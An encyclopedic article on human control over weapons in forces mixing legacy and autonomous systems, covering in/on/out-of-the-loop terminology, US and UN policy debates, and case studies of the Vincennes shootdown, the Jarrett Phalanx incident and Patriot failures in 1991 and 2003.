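# Human control in armed forces that mix older weapons with autonomous ones

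## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Human control over weapons depends on which decisions in an attack people make and which they leave to machines. Armed forces have left some of these decisions to machines for generations, with early examples including sea mines and homing missiles. They are now adding autonomous weapons and software to ships, aircraft and missile batteries designed decades ago. A legacy system is a weapon, sensor or command system from an earlier force that is still in use, often with upgrades. A mixed force operates legacy and autonomous systems together. In a mixed force, one weapon may fire only when a person orders it, another may fire unless a person stops it, and a third may find its own target after launch. Military writers describe these arrangements by placing a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which is the cycle of decisions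 that leads to an attack.

### The steps of an attack

An attack, or engagement, has roughly seven steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain. A person or a machine can carry out each step. The table uses the example of a ship under threat from the air.

| Step | If a person does it | If a machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A lookout sees a smoke trail | A radar registers an echo |
| Track | An operator plots one position after another | Software joins the echoes and predicts the course |
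| Identify | An operator compares course, height and radio replies with known flights | Software assigns an identity from the same data |
| Decide | An officer selects this object for attack | Software selects any object that meets preset criteria |
| Fire | A sailor presses the firing key | Software launches at the moment it calculates to be best |
| Guide | An operator steers the missile or holds a laser on the target | The missile homes in with its own seeker |
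| Assess | The crew look for wreckage or a vanished echo | Software checks for a surviving echo and fires again |

Modern crews usually see a detected object only as a track, the combat system's record of its position, motion and presumed identity. Tracks can be wrong. Two tracks may represent the same aircraft, or an identity that an operator entered in haste may stay on the screen long after better evidence has come in.

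Part of that evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The aircraft may be an airliner that carries no military codes, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder (the box that sends the answer) has failed or holds the wrong code.

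Units share tracks and orders over a radio network called a data link. The best known is Link 16, which NATO forces use. A ship can therefore hold a track that its own radar never picked up, with an identity that someone on another ship assigned. Data links also let a force split the seven steps between units, so that one detects, another decides and a third fires.

People and machines have shared the work of attacking a target for decades. One example is the AMRAAM, or AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile from 1991. A 2024 essay in the magazine Providence describes a typical shot. The pilot finds a track with the fighter's radar, establishes by various means that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best path to hit it. The pilot therefore identifies the target, decides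 to attack and fires, while the missile handles the guidance.

### Three arrangements and three US categories

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, the first weapon does not attack, but the second does. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person supervising or able to step in.

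The most commonly cited official definitions are American and come from the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. One subtype, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, lets its operator "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

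Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. Only the choice of targets has to stay with a person. "Fire and forget" missiles, which need no help after launch, also qualify, but only if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. If a crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded sky, it might hit something nobody chose.

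A "specific target group" means a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a difficult case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The glossary doesn't specify whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. If they do, the commander's choice of a group starts to look like a choice of "tanks in this area", which is a class of target limited by location.

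Writers disagree on how the loop terms fit these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with supervised ones and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. Just Security also pairs the first two this way, but only as a rough match. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. One of its examples is a rifle that aims itself and times its own shot at a target a person has picked. The Congressional Research Service would put that rifle in the loop. The entry also places the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, out of the loop, because a person can't monitor and react nearly as well as the gun can.

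That last disagreement is about more than vocabulary, because one side asks only whether the operator has a way to stop the gun, while the other asks whether a person could use it in time. The Pentagon's definition is closer to the stricter test. It requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, so a stop button that nobody could reach in time might not meet it.

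*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence technologists, lists six positions, including "over", "beside" and "after" the loop, and reserves "in the loop" for systems that need human input at every stage. An AMRAAM would not meet that definition once it left the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's pairing suits a mixed force better because it depends on who selects the target and who can still stop the attack, which one can ask of any weapon, old or new.

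The American definitions are due to change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year thereafter. CSIS wants the new definition to treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This makes some sense in a force where one unit selects targets and another fires, because a definition that covers only the missile leaves out the software that selects its target.

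### Control belongs to a mode

The word "autonomous" is usually better applied to a control mode than to a whole ship or drone. A control mode is the setting that determines which steps of an attack a person performs and which the machine performs, and one weapon may have several. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a person normally controls the gun directly, but that the operator can switch on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a human could track and engage. That switch moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop, even though the gun and ship are the same.

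Similarly, the US Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from its extra senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is designed to work autonomously.

The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the US company Anduril, show that a weapon can be capable of more autonomy than its users allow. Just Security reports that they can recognise and follow targets, coordinate as a swarm and carry out a whole mission without help. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that once the drone finds a potential target, the operator must make the final call to attack or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. The evidence for how forces use the Altius is thin, since it comes from the head of the firm that sells it. But if his account is right, the drone could operate as an autonomous weapon, and its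 design settings and standing procedure keep it semi-autonomous. A procedure is much easier to change than an airframe, and an allied pilot who meets the drone in the air cannot see which procedure is in force.

The Israeli Harpy drone, by contrast, could already detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and according to Just Security it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The crew choose when and where to launch it but not which radar it will attack, and "enemy radars" is a class of target, not a specific group. In a mixed force, therefore, the older weapons are not always under closer human control than the newer ones. The Harpy and the Phalanx are legacy systems, and both can attack something that no person selected, while the much newer Altius reportedly waits for permission.

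### The case against the word "loop"

Several people close to US policy would like to retire the term. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, points out that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". American policy formally uses the phrase only in nuclear matters. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz argues that for other weapons, loop language suggests continuous human oversight during the attack itself, which ordinary weapons have never had. For example, nobody supervises an AMRAAM missile's final approach. Ruling out a new weapon because it lacks this supervision would, by the same reasoning, rule out a good part of the present arsenal.

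Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, holds that a human is always in the loop. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so the question is how well they do those things. The Providence essay uses the AMRAAM missile to show that "in the loop" is ambiguous. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the decision to release the missile, but out of it if it covers only the missile's choice of course. The essay also objects that the phrase starts with the machine's task and then fits the human in, when planners should start with the human's task. Deveraux credits some of the essay's phrases to Joseph Chapa, the first chief responsible AI ethics officer of the Department of the Air Force. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* for meaningful human control as the Defense Department's standard.

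These critics are right that "a human is in the loop" means little until the speaker has said which loop, but the terms still have a use. Deveraux concedes that they may help in understanding a weapon's characteristics, and an important one here is who made the last decision about *this* target. Horowitz offers as reassurance the case of a pilot who has lost communications and launches a future missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks what it finds. He says it differs from an AMRAAM only in having a smarter seeker. But the AMRAAM pilot in the Providence essay had picked out a track and judged it hostile before firing. If the future pilot has picked out no target, the missile selects it instead, which makes the missile autonomous rather than semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's own glossary. A commander authorised both shots and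 answers for both, so a vocabulary that recorded only this would miss the difference that the loop terms capture.

### Judgment, control and command

How much human involvement policy or law should require is a separate dispute, with its own competing phrases. The US directive requires designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make possible "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. According to a 2018 US government paper, no single level of judgment fits every context. A weapon with the human out of the loop can meet this standard, provided the people who launch it have thought carefully enough about the target area and the weapon's limits. Critics find the phrase vague, and Just Security reports that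 US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate.

"Meaningful human control" asks for more. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has direct oversight of a system and can intervene in what it does. From earlier reviews they take four elements that definitions tend to share:

- operators with enough training and clear enough information to decide well
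- a way to intervene, with time to understand the situation first
- a reliable and predictable system
- a framework of accountability from design to retirement

The Harpy fails the second condition. On a strict reading, an AMRAAM in its last seconds fails it too, which is why, as Horowitz reports, Washington has consistently opposed the phrase. A defender could reasonably answer that the pilot intervened at the point that counts, by choosing the target. But that answer tests whether a person selected the target, not whether a person supervises the weapon, so the phrase would need a new definition.

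States disagreed over the two phrases in March 2026, at a meeting of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published at the West Point military academy, reports that over 70 states supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In April the group's chair nonetheless kept the word "control", writing that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for compliance with international law, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

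Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. They take the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt and base it instead on mission command, the practice by which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result and leaves the method to subordinates. In their version, the subordinate may be a machine. They argue, in part, that direct control depends on a steady radio link, which an enemy will try to break, and that it gives up the speed for which forces buy autonomy.

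They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway along. This is an attractive account of delegation, but it has a critical gap as a model for weapons, because approval that comes after a missile has hit is too late.

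### An example: a cruiser, a boat and a fighter

A hypothetical small task group consists of a crewed cruiser from the 1980s, an uncrewed boat new to the fleet, and a piloted fighter overhead. The cruiser carries long-range missiles and a short-range gun, the boat carries interceptors (small missiles that shoot down drones), and the fighter carries AMRAAM air-to-air missiles. A data link shares each one's tracks with the other two.

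| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who can stop the attack | Human position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser's missile | An officer on the cruiser | The same officer, by withholding the order | In the loop |
| Cruiser's gun, on automatic | The gun, by speed, course and range | The gun operator | On the loop |
| Boat's interceptors | The boat | An operator on the cruiser, over the data link | On the loop |
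| Fighter's missile | The pilot | The pilot, until release | In the loop |

The group has no single control mode. The pilot decides what the fighter's own missile attacks but has no say over the other three weapons. The pilot's protection against those is an IFF answer, a friendly label on a track and a flight path that the cruiser expects. The gun in this example has its own radar and cannot send an IFF query, so only the flight path and the operator's alertness protect the pilot from it.

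Suppose the gun begins the day in manual mode, in which it aims and the operator approves each burst. When many drones appear, the operator switches to automatic. That one decision covers every object that comes in fast and close on a course toward the cruiser, until someone turns the mode off. The cruiser is better protected against a mass attack, but a damaged friendly fighter heading for it at speed is in more danger, because the operator now has to notice the fighter and act within seconds to save it instead of simply withholding approval. The fighter's pilot will not know the mode has changed unless someone on the cruiser reports it.

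The boat can change mode without anyone touching a switch. While the link holds, an operator on the cruiser can veto its shots. If the link fails, the operator loses that veto and the boat follows an instruction that people loaded before it sailed. It may hold fire, which is safe for friendly aircraft but leaves a gap in the group's defences. It may engage only tracks that the operator had already approved. Or it may keep selecting targets, which puts the human out of the loop. An enemy could cause this deliberately by jamming the link.

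The break also stops the boat from receiving the cruiser's identity labels. Unless the boat can send an IFF query itself, an aircraft that first appears after the break may be labelled a friend on the cruiser and unknown on the boat. If the boat has kept its permission to fire and the gun is still on automatic, the returning fighter passes two weapons that could attack it without anyone having selected it as a target, and only the gun still has a person who can prevent that.

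## Warships in the Persian Gulf: Vincennes in 1988 and the Phalanx gun in 1991

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian fighter. A human was in the loop, because the captain approved the shot. In February 1991 the automatic Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett reportedly fired at decoys launched by the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds struck Missouri. The gun selected its target automatically, so a human was at most on the loop.

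### Seven minutes aboard Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, whose findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with magnetic tapes from the ship's computers, which had recorded radar tracks, IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses. The testimony and the tapes differed widely, and people have offered competing explanations ever since.

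Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a long-range radar to the computers that manage tracks and weapons. Aegis could follow several hundred contacts at once and automatically send their tracks to other ships over Link 11, an older data link than Link 16. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that telling them apart was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis detected and tracked the aircraft, and people identified it, decided to attack it and fired.

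Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iranian fighters. Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats at the time, and the airliner's route led almost straight towards the ship. Its radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

About three minutes later the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had answered an IFF query in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The crew associated the code in the reply with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner never sent it. Fogarty traced the error to the supervisor's IFF display, which picked up replies only from a selected area. The supervisor had to move this area by hand to follow an aircraft, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that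 day carried radio signals unusually far, and the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

Another operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. Rogers told the task force commander that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander had no usable live data link to Vincennes, so he could not check the identification. He agreed but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. The crew radioed repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot, busy with his climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. One officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

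Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Once it was within 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who was reporting on it over an internal voice circuit, began to say it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, about seven minutes after take-off.

### What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

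The ship's report after the engagement described a very different flight from the one on its own tapes.

| | Tapes, at missile launch | Ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing, as it had since take-off | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF replies | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

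Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, also remembered a climbing aircraft, and the frigate's captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

Fogarty had no firm explanation for the false descent. The coordinator may have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator believed he was watching an F-14 attack, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the plane was falling into the sea, and may have come from that moment.

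Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had very little time left to resolve his other doubts.

Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, gives a reason to doubt the stress explanation. She quotes a medical team's report, reproduced in Rogers's memoir, which found it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would all misperceive the data in the same way. This objection is strong only if these people reached their conclusions separately, but they shared voice circuits on which the coordinator was repeating his claim, and Crowe noted that the three operators who backed him may not have formed their view independently.

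### How track number 4474 may have changed aircraft

Rogers had another explanation, which Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis, set out after interviewing him. Each ship on the data link had its own block of four-digit track numbers, so that everyone could refer to an aircraft by the same number. In Rogers's account, the numbers went wrong as follows:

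1. Vincennes and Sides detect the airliner at almost the same moment. Vincennes numbers it 4474. Sides numbers it 4130, which is outside the block assigned to Sides.
2. Sides briefly drops off the link, returns and reports the same aircraft as 4131.
3. Aegis on Vincennes matches the two tracks, adopts 4131 as the common number and releases 4474 for reuse. It does not alert the crew.
4. Far to the southeast, the destroyer USS Spruance happens to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft from the carrier USS Forrestal.
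5. The British destroyer HMS Manchester, which is joining the link that Vincennes uses, passes on Spruance's track. The A-6 now appears in Vincennes's system as 4474.
6. When the airliner is about 20 miles away, Rogers asks what 4474 is doing. An operator types the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The readout is for the A-6, which is fast and descending, and the crew hear that their target is diving.

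The missiles would still have gone to the airliner, because Aegis also kept an internal number for each track, and the airliner's internal number never changed. On this account, the weapon had the right track throughout, and the only error was in what the crew said to each other about it.

The official timeline supports part of this. It shows the airliner's track number changing from 4474 to 4131. It also records that about two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got data for a different aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is much closer than the airliner's to the 445 knots in the ship's report.

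The inquiry nonetheless ruled out a "track crossover" because it found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This doesn't quite answer Rogers's complaint that the number 4474 passed from one aircraft to another. Rogers says the investigators were briefed on the track data, but Roberts found no sign that they used it in their report.

The rest is later reconstruction, including the misnumbering by Sides, the route by which the A-6's track arrived, Rogers's question and the typed reply. Much of it comes from a captain with an obvious interest in the result. Dotterway tried to test statistically whether the crew had mistaken the second aircraft's movements for the airliner's. She plotted altitude against range for the readings from the tapes and found an almost perfect straight line once she left out the second aircraft's reading. But that reading's range of 110 miles already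 showed that it came from a different aircraft. The plot cannot show that the crew confused the two aircraft's movements, and one reading is not enough to establish a descent.

The timing is also a problem. Aegis dropped 4474 from its files about forty seconds after the operator looked at it. By Fogarty's reckoning, the altitude reports to Rogers first went wrong at that moment or later. The coordinator said he reported a descent at 11, 10 and 9 miles. Those reports can hardly have come from a live readout of the A-6. The mix-up may have first suggested a dive, but it does not explain why he kept reporting one when his own console would have shown a climb. Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, leaves the question open, and *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, treats the account as possible but unproven.

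### Jarrett's gun and Missouri's chaff

Vincennes had a working Phalanx that morning, but the crew had set it to automatic with "hold fire" on, so it would not shoot. On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the Phalanx on Jarrett could fire.

In automatic mode, a Phalanx searches for objects near the ship. If an object is close enough, is moving within a set range of speeds and seems to be heading for the ship, the gun locks on and fires. Its radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets to correct the aim. None of these tests identifies who owns the object or what lies behind it. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes a later accident in which a Japanese destroyer was supposed to fire its Phalanx at a banner towed by an American A-6. The banner contained radar-reflecting material to make it easier to lock onto, but the gun shot down the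 aircraft.

Missouri was a Second World War battleship that the US Navy had modernised in the 1980s, adding cruise missiles and four Phalanx guns. It was shelling the Kuwaiti coast to make Iraq expect a landing. Before dawn Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at it. One fell into the sea, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other. Missouri had meanwhile launched flares and chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that draws a missile away from a ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* credits these decoys with confusing the missile. Missouri's Phalanx guns were on automatic by then but did not fire.

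According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the accident happened that afternoon, during a false alarm. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between it and Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri. The Navy's statement, issued more than six months after the war, described the damage as superficial.

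The War Zone gives no radar measurements from Jarrett, so any explanation of why the chaff passed the gun's tests is partly inference. Chaff is designed to reflect radar strongly. A cloud hanging in the wind would normally be too slow to count as a missile, but the cartridges leave their launcher at speed, and any that burst between the two ships had been travelling towards Jarrett. There may briefly have been a strong echo at close range, approaching fast. If so, the accident did not require a malfunction on either ship. The chaff would have created a false target, as intended, and the gun would have fired because that target met its criteria, with Missouri behind it.

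### How far each case is evidence about autonomy

Vincennes is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people made the decisions that killed the passengers. Supporters of more automation can point to Fogarty's remark that Rogers might have held fire had he used only the computer's data. But that data also showed an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield closing on the ship. A weapon set to attack any such aircraft that ignored its warnings would have shot down the airliner too. The tapes show that Aegis measured altitude well, but they don't show that it would have made the right decision.

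Critics of automation also cite the case. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, include it among four air-defence failures and argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". This describes Rogers's position fairly well, since he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, and he depended on what others told him. But the details fit the argument less closely. The false F-14 identification began with a manual task, moving the patch of sky that the IFF display covered, and Fogarty recommended looking into automating it. If the track-number account is right, a second error began with an automatic change that nobody announced. So the designers may have automated too little in the first case and failed to provide an alert in the second.

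Display design also mattered, because the large screens could not show altitude as it changed. *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads during combat.

Stress, training and procedure explain much more. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots with one gun jammed, and books and equipment were falling off the consoles. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not finished qualifying for the post, and the tactical information coordinator, who thought him weak, began to take the lead. Rogers's main adviser on air defence was also working a radio. He passed on the report of a descent without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown a climb. A rule requiring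 someone to check the altitude before the captain fired might have saved the airliner without changing the weapon's autonomy.

The Jarrett incident is better evidence about autonomy, though it was far less serious and is less well documented. Nobody on Jarrett had to misread a display or mistake the chaff for a missile. Once the gun was on automatic, the chaff Missouri launched to defend itself was enough to make it fire. People still played a part, since Exeter's crew misjudged the smoke and Jarrett's crew chose the mode. A rule that ships warn one another before launching chaff might also have helped, as might a "hold fire" setting like the one on Vincennes.

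Holding fire also carries a risk, because someone then has to release the gun in time. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in the same gulf. The Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported that 37 sailors died and that investigators were looking first at the state of the ship's Phalanx. With that precedent, and a real Silkworm attack only hours earlier, the crew of Jarrett had good reason to leave the gun on automatic.

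## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Like the Phalanx, it can fire automatically, but its targets are far beyond the crew's sight. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking them for missiles, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

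### What the operator does in each mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van called the engagement control station, where two soldiers watch the tracks. Several batteries form a battalion, whose command post coordinates them.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system's two modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

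| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Ranks threats and recommends targets | Selects targets and fires |
| Operator | Authorises each engagement | Watches and can halt an engagement |
| If the operator does nothing | The battery does not fire | The battery fires |
| Human position | In the loop | On the loop |

In both modes the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

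The Patriot's setting for identifying targets is separate from its setting for engaging them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that operators can identify each track by hand or let the computer do it. When the system is in semi-automatic mode, a person may therefore approve an attack on a target that only the computer has identified.

An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and says it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army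 first fielded Patriot in 1984 and told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct every step, and in 1991 crews used automatic mode against Scuds.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected a battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in place for days and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. The GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by congressional investigators, explains how these conditions exposed an error in the software's timekeeping.

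When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. It then processes echoes only from that area, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The stored value was about one part in a million too small, or 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). After 100 hours the error was:

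- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: about 0.343 seconds

The GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target would fall outside the gate. By 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. It could not track the Scud and did not fire.

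However, a slow clock should not have caused this by itself. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If both readings are 0.343 seconds low, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other.

According to Skeel, programmers had updated only part of the old code. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, they had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer could then subtract a time converted by the old routine from one converted by the new. For two pulses one second apart after 100 hours, it would calculate a gap of 1.343 seconds and look for the Scud more than half a kilometre too far along its path. Skeel attributes this account only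 to "further inquiries", and the GAO does not mention it. But his arithmetic shows that a consistently slow clock would not have been enough to cause the failure, so something must have made the readings inconsistent.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials thought other users were not running their batteries that long, and did not work out when tracking would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took only 60 to 90 seconds, and doing so every few hours would have reset the clock.

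The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport, but *Machine Failing* says the Army had not made the update a priority. In either mode, the operators could act only on tracks the system gave them, so a human in the loop could not have approved a shot at a missile the computer had failed to track.

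### The Tornado: eight contributory factors

The Army left the 1991 war confident in automatic mode, although there had already been signs that Patriot might mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses involving Patriot. In the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a soldier recalls spending two hours in a chemical suit because radar had mistaken returning B-52 bombers for Scuds.

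Patriot's assigned role in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the soldiers. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired.

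The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was a fault in the aircraft's IFF, whose encrypted reply, known as Mode 4, would have prevented the attack. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. They thought its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedure for flying without IFF only if they knew theirs had failed.

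The battery had an IFF problem too, because nobody had loaded its equipment with the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that coalition aircraft also used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. It is less certain that the codes would have saved this aircraft, because a power failure could have stopped its Mode 1 replies as well.

Communications problems may partly explain the missing codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado. The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missile system was selecting targets by itself.

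The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base with no IFF reply matched these criteria. The air base's approach procedures added to the danger, because planners had not taken the Patriots' positions and likely lines of fire into account.

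The Ministry said the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report. The difference matters because the British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, as its flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

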